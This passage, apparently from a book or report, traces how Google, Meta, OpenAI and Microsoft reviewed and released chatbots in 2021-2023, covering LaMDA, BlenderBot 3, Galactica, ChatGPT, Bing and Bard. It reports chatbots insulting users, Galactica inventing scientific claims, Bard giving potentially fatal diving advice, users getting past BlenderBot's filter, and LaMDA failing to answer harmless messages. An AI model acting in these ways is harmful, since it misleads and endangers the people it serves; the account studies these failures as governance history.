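Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) lists seven goals, including avoiding unfair bias and testing AI for safety, and four kinds of AI the company will not build. If a technology carries a material risk of harm, Google promises to proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. This leaves a lot to judgment, because the principles don't set an acceptable rate of unsafe or ungrounded replies. Nobody could tell from LaMDA's scores alone whether it met the principles.

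Google set up a Responsible Innovation team to apply the principles. The team, which included ethicists, lawyers, social scientists and human rights specialists, made the first assessment of a project. A group of senior experts advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. They completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months and approved most projects. Google held back a few products, most notably a general-purpose facial recognition service.

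A review began when a team asked for advice or when reviewers noticed a new project. The reviewers decided which principles applied, estimated the possible benefits and harms, and consulted internal experts on subjects such as privacy and fairness. They also looked at how Google had decided similar cases, and their decision could become a precedent for later ones, as Google's *AI Principles review process* explains. A review could end in approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, or refusal, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

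By 2021 Google called the executive group the Advanced Technology Review Council. Its members were senior product, research and business leaders, and they made the final decision on new AI applications that might affect several products. LaMDA seems to have been such an application, because Google wanted to use it in Search, Assistant and its office software. In 2021 the council ruled that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any without a full AI Principles review.

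The review system could stop products with commercial value. Besides facial recognition, Google's cloud computing division paused custom AI for judging people's creditworthiness because it might discriminate by race or gender. This makes it more believable that safety and fairness concerns counted against the chatbot. But in cases that reached the council, executives who also had to think about the business made the final decision, and reviewers could not veto a launch the executives approved.

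Google published little about how it handled Meena and LaMDA. Nemade gave one reason for the refusal, and the spokesman mentioned only "various reasons". Neither identified the group that made the decision or said what the builders would have to change. Without a target for safety or accuracy, the builders couldn't know how close they were to a release, and outsiders can't tell whether the builders' chatbot failed a test or executives were just nervous about releasing it.

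### Timnit Gebru's departure

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her. She said she had refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complained about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough.

Gebru and Google were arguing over a paper, not a decision to launch a chatbot. But if a company can press its employees to retract unwelcome research, outsiders may never see some of the evidence they need to judge a later launch. This is concerning even if Google was right about the paper's quality, because Google was judging criticism of a technology it was developing.

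In May 2021, a week before Pichai presented LaMDA, Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. In its 2021 progress update, the company described changes it had made after "a prominent researcher left", almost certainly a reference to Gebru. It said it had changed how it reviews research papers to make the process more consistent and transparent, assigned human resources specialists to review some sensitive departures, and more than doubled its employee retention team. It had also brought dozens of groups working on responsible AI into one organization.

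These changes suggest that Google saw weaknesses in how it had reviewed papers and handled departures, but they gave critics no power over launches. By the end of 2021, Google had lost a researcher who had warned about the risks of language models and two engineers who thought it was too slow to release one.

### AI Test Kitchen

In 2022 Google let members of the public use LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. It announced the app in May and began rolling it out on August 25 to small groups in the United States who had requested access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reported that Android users would get access first and iPhone users in the following weeks. Later that year Google extended the app to Australia and New Zealand.

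The app offered three tasks. In "Imagine It", users named a place and LaMDA described it. In "List It", they gave a goal, such as making a pizza, and LaMDA broke it into steps. Only "Talk About It" allowed an open-ended conversation, which was limited to dogs. Gizmodo Australia reported that LaMDA played a tennis ball in this task.

Before the launch, specialists had red-teamed the model. Google (2022) reported that LaMDA sometimes produced stereotypes based on gender or culture, and sometimes failed to respond to messages containing certain terms because it couldn't distinguish harmless uses from hostile ones. Google added several limits and said these had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

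| Limit | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Small groups of users, one country at a time | A failure that reached everyone at once |
| Ready-made follow-up questions in "Imagine It" | Users steering the story toward harmful material |
| A single goal and a list as the answer in "List It" | A long exchange that gradually wore down the safeguards |
| Dogs as the only subject in "Talk About It" | Conversation drifting to subjects where a bad reply could do more damage |
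| Filters on words and phrases | Sexual, hateful, violent, dangerous or illegal content, and the release of personal information |

Google explained what the filters were for and said it kept conversations on topic because the model could otherwise generate endless, free-flowing dialogue. The other purposes in the table are inferences from how the app worked. In the early version, according to 9to5Google, "Imagine It" users chose from a few questions that the app generated, so they had few chances to type something hostile. None of the tasks had a "repeat after me" function like the one that had ruined Tay.

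The limits also reduced what Google could learn. A conversation about dogs was unlikely to show how LaMDA would handle a question about medicine, politics or suicide. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, which gave Google more information than the Meena score had. But Google still depended on users to spot false statements, and users could easily rate a reply as nice when it contained a plausible but invented claim about an unfamiliar breed.

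## August 2022 to February 2023: public previews of BlenderBot, Galactica, ChatGPT and Bing

While Google was letting small groups talk to LaMDA about dogs, three other companies opened four much less restricted systems to the public, presenting them all as unfinished. Meta launched the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and Galactica, a model that wrote scientific text, in November. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023.

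| | BlenderBot 3 | Galactica | ChatGPT | Bing chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Adults in the United States | Anyone | Anyone with an account | People admitted from a waitlist |
| Label | Research project | Research demo | Research preview | Preview |
| Faults visible before launch | Factual errors and gaps in the safety filter | Invented statements, a fault of all language models | Many limitations, according to OpenAI's chief executive | Hostile replies to users in India |
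| First failures | Rude, wrong and off-topic replies | Plausible but false science | Poor results on some tasks | Hostile replies in long conversations |
| Company's response | Kept it online and collected ratings | Closed the demo after three days | Kept it online | Capped the length of conversations, then widened access |

### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and remember what users told it. Meta put the model on a public website, where visitors had to accept terms explaining the research before they could chat. Meta wanted ordinary users because paid testers follow instructions about what to discuss, so their conversations may not resemble what the public wants from a chatbot. It expected some people to attack the model. The researchers also wrote that harms are often unexpected,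 and that real conversations with real people may be the best test of safety.

A separate program checked each user's message and each draft reply, and the chatbot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. It gave prepared answers about self-harm and medical subjects such as Covid. Shuster and colleagues published examples of users getting past the filter anyway, and of the chatbot making factual mistakes or appearing to be sentient.

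In tests without the filter, automated tools flagged 1.1% of the large model's replies to harmless messages, but 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages written to provoke it. On the website, users flagged about 15 of the large model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. The true number may be higher, because users rated only about 7% of the messages.

Users were often ruder than the chatbot. Crowd workers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages to be bad, and 42% of the bad ones to be rude or inappropriate. This mattered because Meta planned to train later versions on conversations and ratings from the site. Microsoft's Tay had shown that hostile users could corrupt a chatbot that learned from them, so BlenderBot 3 didn't learn during conversations. Instead, Meta planned to remove bad data and retrain it in separate batches.

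Shuster and colleagues tested how well a model could learn from people when some of them were trolls. When half of the people supplying training data were trolls, a model that learned from everyone made errors 31% of the time. The best method used each person's whole record as well as each message, and reduced the error rate to 12%. With no trolls, the rate was about 4%.

Meta kept the site open while it gathered feedback. It also offered the largest version to approved researchers and let anyone download two smaller ones, which it couldn't recall even if it closed the site.

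### Galactica's three days

Meta advertised Galactica as more authoritative than a chatbot. According to VentureBeat (2023), the company trained it on material including 48 million scientific papers and said it could summarize research, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles.

*Galactica* (2022), the technical paper, reported that the model scored 68.2% on a test of equations, against 49.0% for the latest version of GPT-3. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for Google's larger PaLM model. Both results were impressive at the time, but Galactica still got nearly a third of the equations and four fifths of the math problems wrong. Scientists who asked it for an encyclopedia article needed to know how often its claims were false, which these comparisons with other models didn't measure.

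Meta opened the Galactica demo on November 15, 2022. Users soon found that it wrote confident, plausible but false scientific text. The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected that Meta had presented Galactica as a source of facts. In an MIT Technology Review article that World Culture Pictorial reposted, he compared the demo to a game in which a person starts a sentence and lets autocomplete finish the story.

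Meta closed the Galactica demo on November 17. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it" (Stuff, 2022). The model's code remained available to anyone, according to The Conversation. People who knew how to run it could still generate false papers, but scientists who needed the web demo could no longer check what the model did.

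BlenderBot 3 also made things up, but Meta kept it online. The difference is probably what Meta told people to use each system for. A false remark in casual conversation may do little damage, but a false statement in what looks like a scientific article can mislead readers who never saw the demo or its "research" label. Meta could have discovered much of this by having a few dozen scientists ask Galactica for articles about their own fields.

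### ChatGPT and the uninformed directors

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview on November 30, 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it in a series of posts that Willison later called "low key". Altman described it as an early demo with many limitations, but predicted that talking to computers would become "a big deal". The launch started a rush of investment and competition in AI, and OpenAI never withdrew the preview. The magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* reported that Altman did not regret the release and considered it a public service.

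Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, said on a podcast in 2024 that the company hadn't told the board beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, according to Fortune (2024). She also accused Altman of giving the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

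Toner had helped remove Altman in November 2023, so she had a reason to present his conduct unfavorably, but she was describing how she herself had heard the news. Altman did consider at least one release important enough to raise with the directors in advance. On October 1, 2022, he emailed them about releasing a model "soon, before Stability or someone else does". The email, which became public in a 2026 lawsuit, may have concerned a model other than ChatGPT.

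OpenAI directors who had not heard about the ChatGPT launch could not ask what staff thought of it, so an employee with doubts could have reached the board only by going around the chief executive.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was preparing its own chatbot. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times, some Microsoft employees were concerned about ChatGPT and about their limited access to OpenAI's models. Unnamed people told the newspaper that a few Microsoft teams could see a model's code and weights but most could not. Most of the staff building products with the technology therefore had to judge it from its replies.

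### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and gradually admitted people from a waitlist. Within about a week, early users reported mistakes and disturbing replies. Microsoft responded that the product was a work in progress and that the week had been a learning experience, according to ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress*.

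The best-known of these users, New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, an old Microsoft code name. The exchange left him "deeply unsettled". Fortune (2023) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he was glad the conversation was happening in the open, and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

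Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. A language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, so strange or hostile text in a conversation makes more of it likely to follow. Starting a new conversation removes that text.

The cap works only if hostile replies become more likely as a conversation gets longer. In an invented example, the chance of a hostile reply is 1 in 100,000 on each of the first five turns and 1 in 1,000 on each later turn. A 50-turn conversation then has a 4.4% chance of at least one hostile reply, and a five-turn conversation has a 0.005% chance. If the risk were the same on every turn, ten five-turn conversations would produce as many hostile replies, on average, as one 50-turn conversation.

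The same figures cast doubt on Scott's claim, because they imply that a company could easily miss this fault in short test conversations but find it in longer ones. A company that ran 10,000 five-turn conversations would have only a 39% chance of seeing a hostile reply. If it ran 100 conversations of 50 turns each, the chance would be 99%, with a tenth as many messages.

Microsoft also measured whether replies were grounded, as Google had for LaMDA, but it defined the term differently. Microsoft (2023) counted a statement as grounded if the search results, recent conversation or other material given to the model supported it. A reply that repeated a user's false statement could therefore count as grounded. The measure was also of little use for assessing threats and insults, which often contain no factual claim to check.

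On February 22, less than a week after making major fixes to the chatbot, Microsoft brought it to phones, according to Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023). That left the company little time to learn how well the fixes worked.

OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 to Bing, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to everyone only weeks earlier, so it seems to have been concerned about this model and this use rather than public previews in general. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's vice president for consumer marketing, defended the launch by saying that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab.

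### The test in India

Users had already warned Microsoft. Months before Roose's conversation, an earlier version of the chatbot told a user in India named Gupta, "You are alone and powerless." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot said that would be futile and called Gupta "delusional or paranoid". By late November 2022, people were describing similar behavior on Microsoft's public support forum, Futurism reported.

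Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, and that the results had helped it develop the new Bing. If so, the company had more than two years of experience with such tests and at least two months' notice of this fault. The reports may never have reached the people preparing the launch, or those people may have thought the new model had solved the problem.

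The Indian test later led to a dispute about who had approved it. Microsoft and OpenAI shared a review body called the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that the two companies had set up the process in 2021 and had agreed on capability thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold, the board was supposed to review it before its first release or before either company put it into a product. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

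Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, gave a different account to the New York Times in June 2024, in an article republished by the NZ Herald. He said some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft's 2022 test in India used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also said he had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

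Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this. He said the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam. This contradicts Shaw's denial and supports the central part of Kokotajlo's account, although Kokotajlo had heard about the missing approval secondhand.

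Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Tasha McCauley, one of its directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that in the same winter Altman told the directors that the joint safety body had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The test became one of the grievances that led the directors to briefly remove Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

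Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the model in the Indian test posed no significant risk. AIChief reported that she objected because companies need to set strong precedents before the technology becomes more powerful. If a company can skip a review of a fairly harmless model without consequences, its employees have little reason to expect it to wait for a review of a dangerous one.

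However, approval might not have prevented the hostile replies. The safety board decided when to review a model based on its capabilities, and a model doesn't need to be very capable to insult someone. A reviewer looking for dangerous knowledge could approve a chatbot that becomes abusive after 30 turns.

### Testing the argument for iterative deployment

Scott and Mehdi were defending a version of iterative deployment. The full argument for it is that laboratory tests miss many real uses, early harms are small because early models are weak, developers can fix the faults they find, and society adapts to each model before a stronger one arrives. If all this is true, a series of early releases is safer than years of private development followed by one large launch.

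The four previews support the claim about laboratory tests, but less strongly than Scott suggested. BlenderBot 3's users talked to it in ways that paid testers had not, and Meta learned how many of those users were trolls. But users in India had already reported Bing's hostility, and a modest test with scientists would probably have revealed Galactica's false articles. A public release is most useful for learning what people want to do with a chatbot and how often they do it, but it is a poor substitute for testing obvious uses in advance.

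The scale of early harm depends on the size of the audience as well as the strength of the model. Meta did little to advertise BlenderBot 3, and users flagged about 20 rude messages from its two versions in the period that Shuster and colleagues studied. At 100 million messages a day, the large model's flag rate of 0.16% would produce 160,000 flagged messages daily. Microsoft's waitlist for Bing gave it some control over the volume of messages. ChatGPT had no waitlist, so the preview could become a mass product without OpenAI making a further decision to expand it.

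Companies had mixed success in fixing faults. Microsoft capped the length of Bing's conversations within days, which reduced the problem but did not make the model less prone to hostile replies. The cap also prevented long conversations that were useful or harmless. Meta had no quick way to stop Galactica from making things up, and closed the demo. Finding a fault also helps only if the company acts on it, and Microsoft had complaints from India in November but launched a chatbot with a similar fault in February.

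William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in 2024, told the New York Times that he hadn't joined to release things, "see what happens and fix them afterward". His objection is strongest where a fault can do lasting damage before anyone fixes it. Unlike an insult from Bing, which was unpleasant but brief, a false scientific article can keep circulating after the demo that produced it has closed.

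*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, contrasts testing "in the wild" with keeping products in the laboratory until developers have fully tested them and made them safe. No developer can fully meet that standard, since any test can miss a rare failure. But a company can complete the tests it knows how to run, and limit the release to a small audience until it has dealt with the results.

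The claim that society adapts is the hardest to judge from such a short period. Scientists recognized Galactica's weakness within three days, which shows that experts can respond quickly to errors in their own fields, but other readers had less knowledge to help them spot such errors. Galactica, ChatGPT and Bing chat also came out within 12 weeks of one another, so schools, newspapers and governments had little time to adjust to one before the next appeared.

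### Claude and the race to release

The argument for iterative deployment also leaves out the effect on competitors. A company that releases a chatbot early learns from its users, but it may also pressure rivals into shortening their own tests.

Suppose the lessons from an early preview prevent $4 million of harm, but the preview also leads three rivals to skip a trial stage like the one in the earlier GPT-2 example. If that stage would have prevented about $1.9 million of harm at each company, skipping it causes about $5.7 million of extra harm. The public is then about $1.7 million worse off, ignoring whatever people gain from using the chatbots sooner. The company that released first may still regard its preview as a success, because the additional failures happen at other companies.

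Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it that year. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Toner and others about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say, contrasted this decision with the launch of ChatGPT. The paper was about costly signals, which are words or actions that would be damaging for someone who didn't mean them. Delaying a finished product, and losing customers and publicity as a result, is better evidence that a company cares about safety than an announcement, which any company can make.

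A delay is better evidence that a company cares about safety if it costs more than the company gains from it commercially. If a delay costs $50 million and the reputation for caution it brings is worth $60 million, even a company with no interest in safety would delay. If the reputation is worth only $20 million, a company would delay only if it valued something else, such as slowing the race, at $30 million or more. Outsiders seldom know either figure, and they may not know whether the company was also short of processors or unsure that its product would sell.

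In his October 2022 email, Altman made the opposite prediction, telling the directors that releasing a model first would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones and make it harder for new projects to raise money. After ChatGPT came out, the reverse happened. Google hurried to launch its own chatbot in early 2023, and Anthropic released Claude the same year. Microsoft is a less clear example because it was already testing chat in Bing before ChatGPT appeared, though ChatGPT's popularity may have affected how soon Bing's chat feature launched and how quickly it expanded.

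Anthropic's restraint had the same weakness as OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, since it lasted only until another developer released something comparable. If Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022, the rush to release chatbots might have started then. By waiting, it may have given other companies a few more months to test theirs. Microsoft received complaints from India about its chatbot during that period.

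## 2023: Google launches Bard despite staff objections

On March 21, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google began letting the public use its chatbot Bard. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which executives had kept out of Google's products. Employees who tested Bard had reported dangerous answers, and two of the company's reviewers reportedly recommended blocking the launch.

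### The "code red"

In December 2022 Google was still publicly urging caution. James Manyika, its senior vice president for technology and society, told a conference that AI brought "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

Google's management had declared a "code red" less than a month after ChatGPT's launch. Chief executive Sundar Pichai moved several teams onto AI products, and the company planned to unveil 20 of them in 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). An employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that Google was "trying to respond super quickly".

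The reviewers had to move faster too. An internal presentation described a fast-track process called the "Green Lane" and said Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, met research and safety executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council, which had the final say on sensitive AI projects. He told them that Pichai was pushing hard for releases.

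Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, attended that meeting. In a recording, she told her staff that Walker's message had been "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives said they would maintain safety standards. These details come from a New York Times investigation that drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Communications Today republished it as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

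*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal, draws on interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. It describes a December meeting where Gennai told her team that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored each product's readiness for release in several categories. Gennai said products still had to score 100% on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, instead of 99%.

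Bloomberg didn't explain how Google calculated the scores. If a score is the share of tests a product passes, lowering the threshold from 99% to 80% allows 20 times as many failures. Google's published AI Principles contained no such numbers, so outsiders could not have noticed the change.

### The demonstration and the staff test

Pichai announced Bard on February 6 and opened it to trusted testers the same day. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) promised that outside feedback and internal testing would ensure that Bard's replies met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness", but he did not define that standard. He suggested, among other uses, having Bard explain discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old.

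In a promotional clip, Bard incorrectly answered a question about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google's value fell by $100 billion overnight, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*. Google had chosen this answer for an advertisement, and apparently nobody had checked it, though one wrong answer is little evidence of how often Bard was wrong.

The following week Pichai asked all employees to spend two to four hours questioning Bard and flagging bad answers. They were to report anything that resembled medical or financial advice, because errors there could do the most damage. Google had just started laying off about 12,000 people, and *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs* (Maxwell and Langley, 2023) describes employees using the test to express that frustration. One asked Bard whether a chief executive who had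 laid off 12,000 people should cheerfully ask the rest to play with a chatbot, and Bard replied that it was inappropriate.

Some complaints about Bard were therefore partly complaints about management, but anger over layoffs doesn't explain the more specific reports. One employee wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". Others called it "a pathological liar" and "cringe-worthy".

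In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. According to Insurance Journal, many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple factual questions, but Bloomberg didn't report how many opposed the launch. Mollman (2023) reported that employees questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, about the company's plans at a company-wide meeting on March 2.

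Google had given about 80,000 employees and 10,000 trusted testers access to Bard by the launch, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023). If each employee held only 10 conversations, the test produced 800,000. By the rule of three, that gives a 95% chance of seeing any random fault that occurs at least once in about 270,000 conversations. The test was large enough to find serious faults and did find some, and the dispute over Bard is about what Google did with the results.

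### The altered risk evaluation

In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. They believed the chatbot wasn't ready, despite its safeguards. Accounts differ on what Gennai did next.

| Account | Who gave it | What Gennai did with the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | People familiar with the matter | Overruled the finding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm |
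| The New York Times | Two people familiar with the process | Removed the recommendation to block the launch and played down the severity of the risks |
| Reply to The New York Times | Gennai, by email | Corrected "inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks and harms |
| Reply to Bloomberg | Gennai, in a statement | Added to the list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders |

Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. A group of senior leaders in product, research and business "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

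These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gennai could have added new risks while describing the existing ones as less severe. In the replies that the two news organizations published, she doesn't deny removing the recommendation, and her view that reviewers shouldn't have made one would explain why she removed it. The remaining disagreement is over whether her changes made Bard look more or less dangerous, and outsiders would need both versions of the document to settle that.

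It also matters whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to block the launch. If they knew and approved it anyway, they overrode the objection, as they had the authority to do. If they saw only a list of risks, they didn't learn the reviewers' conclusion. Gennai's statement answers the charge that she launched Bard by herself, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

The reviewers had asked Google not to launch Bard. The company told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

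### What the word "experiment" changed

*Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), Google's launch announcement, called Bard "an early experiment". People in the United States and the United Kingdom could join a waitlist. Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation. Bard often showed several drafts of a reply and had a button for checking answers in Google's search engine. The announcement gave an example of a mistake by Bard, which had given the wrong scientific name for a houseplant.

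Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. Calling Bard an experiment also affected who could stop the launch. Large language models needed a full AI Principles review before launch, which could end in refusal. If reviewers of an experiment weren't supposed to say whether to proceed, Bard's reviewers could describe the danger but no longer recommend refusal. Only executives whom Pichai was pressing to release products could then decide that the danger was too great.

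Two employees told Bloomberg that most ethics reviews of Google's products were voluntary in any case, apart from those in its cloud division and in sensitive areas such as children and biometrics. (Google (2026) now describes expert reviews of its AI launches.)

The standard also became vaguer. Pichai had promised a high bar in February, but on launch day he told employees, "Things will go wrong." In the launch announcement, Google gave no figure for how often Bard's factual replies lacked support, although it had published one for LaMDA. A general warning about mistakes does not distinguish minor errors, such as misnaming a houseplant, from dangerous ones, such as diving advice that could be fatal.

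The label could reduce harm only if it led people to check what Bard told them, because it did not make dangerous replies less likely. For example, if Bard gave dangerous replies to 1,000 users and the label led 600 of them to check another source, the other 400 would be as exposed as they would have been without it.

Google also gave people mixed messages about whether to check Bard's answers. In February Pichai advertised Bard as drawing on the web to provide "fresh, high-quality responses". In July Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google's UK business, told the BBC that Bard wasn't meant for looking up specific facts and that users should check its answers with a search engine. Fortune (2023) noted that Bard's home page had a warning about errors but not her advice.

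The waitlist limited the audience, but perhaps not for long. In *Google Bard is now live*, Willison (2023) wrote that he and other people he talked to got access within a few hours of signing up. Search Engine Land (2023) reported that, on the first day, Bard told one user that its training data included Gmail, which Google denied, and told another that Google had already shut it down. Bard also sided with the government in an antitrust case against Google. These replies were embarrassing rather than dangerous. Still, a company that admits new users within hours has little time to learn from one group before the next arrives.

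### Why objections like these fail

Bard's reviewers had a formal role and put their finding in writing, and many of their colleagues shared at least some of their doubts. Three studies of technology workers help explain why this didn't stop the launch. They can't show how often objections succeed, because their participants weren't a representative sample.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

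Their participants had little formal authority. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, so ethics staff had to persuade them to spend time and money on a problem. Most people they approached were friendly, but a former employee of a large company recalled the usual answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Participants had more success when they joined at the design stage. Bard's reviewers delivered their finding in the month of the launch, six weeks after Pichai had announced the product.

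Ethics staff also struggled to express their concerns in numbers. When one participant recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?", and he often had no clear answer. Another had to find evidence that a company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its product down, and he never saw any that was strong enough. The cost of a delay is easy to calculate, but the harm it would prevent is only a possibility, so a company that requires proof of harm before it accepts a delay will usually launch.

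Competition makes this harder. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. One executive feared that a company that followed rules its rivals ignored would be "at a disadvantage". Another participant said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". That argument is persuasive when executives fear a scandal, but after ChatGPT, Google's executives had reason to fear delay more than a scandal.

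Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued for speed in an internal email in March 2023. He wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later, and that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term. He assumed that any harm could be reversed but a lost market could not be regained.

Ethical concerns are also harder to resolve when they call more of an organization's business into question, according to *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023). Some of the concerns in the study were about a bug, while others were about a feature, a whole product or the company's reason for existing. The findings come from a survey of 115 people, mostly software engineers, and interviews with 21 of them.

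One engineer reported a possible error in safety software for construction cranes. His company was eager to investigate after several serious crane accidents and traced the problem to a data entry mistake. The same engineer also objected to a feature that rounded off map coordinates and would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary, but the client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

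Google treats a bad answer about scuba diving as a bug, so it can thank the tester, add a filter and keep its launch date. An employee who writes "Please do not launch" is objecting to the whole product, and employees can't register that view in a program where they only flag bad answers one at a time. Many reports of individual errors may never lead to a decision about whether the product is ready.

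Objectors also lose allies when companies reorganize. Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern who had three bosses in three months. In January 2023 Google laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team, including the team's head of governance and programs. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the team building Bing's chatbot and documented their concerns after its launch, including that users might mistake it for a person. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

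Finally, objecting is risky for the employee. Google staff responsible for safety and ethics told Bloomberg they had been instructed not to get in the way of the new AI tools or try to kill them. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, said that people in such jobs were "literally hired to say, I don’t think this is population-ready". One participant in the study by Ali and colleagues left his company because he expected to have to deliver that kind of news without protection.

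The engineers surveyed by Widder and colleagues named other pressures, such as dependents, medical conditions and work visas that would force them to leave the country if they didn't quickly find another job. Some resigned, but their employers could replace them. Others stayed and accepted the result. IT Brew (2026) reported that in a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Those developers worked on all kinds of software, not just AI.

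An engineer working on hospital software successfully refused to rush out an update, telling his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not put patients at risk. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. He could identify who would be hurt, and the company apparently needed him to do the work. Bard's reviewers had less leverage because the possible victims were unknown and Google could launch without their help.

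Failed objections may also be overrepresented in public accounts. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Journalists may therefore never hear about an employee who privately persuaded a company to drop a chatbot.

### Amazon Q

Amazon employees raised similar concerns about the company's chatbot Q, but after its release. Amazon announced Q, an assistant for businesses, in late November 2023 and offered it as a free preview. Three days later, employees were warning that it was "experiencing severe hallucinations and leaking confidential data", according to documents that Platformer obtained and quoted in *Amazon's Q has 'severe hallucinations' and leaks confidential data in public preview*. The data reportedly included the locations of data centers, internal discount programs and unreleased features.

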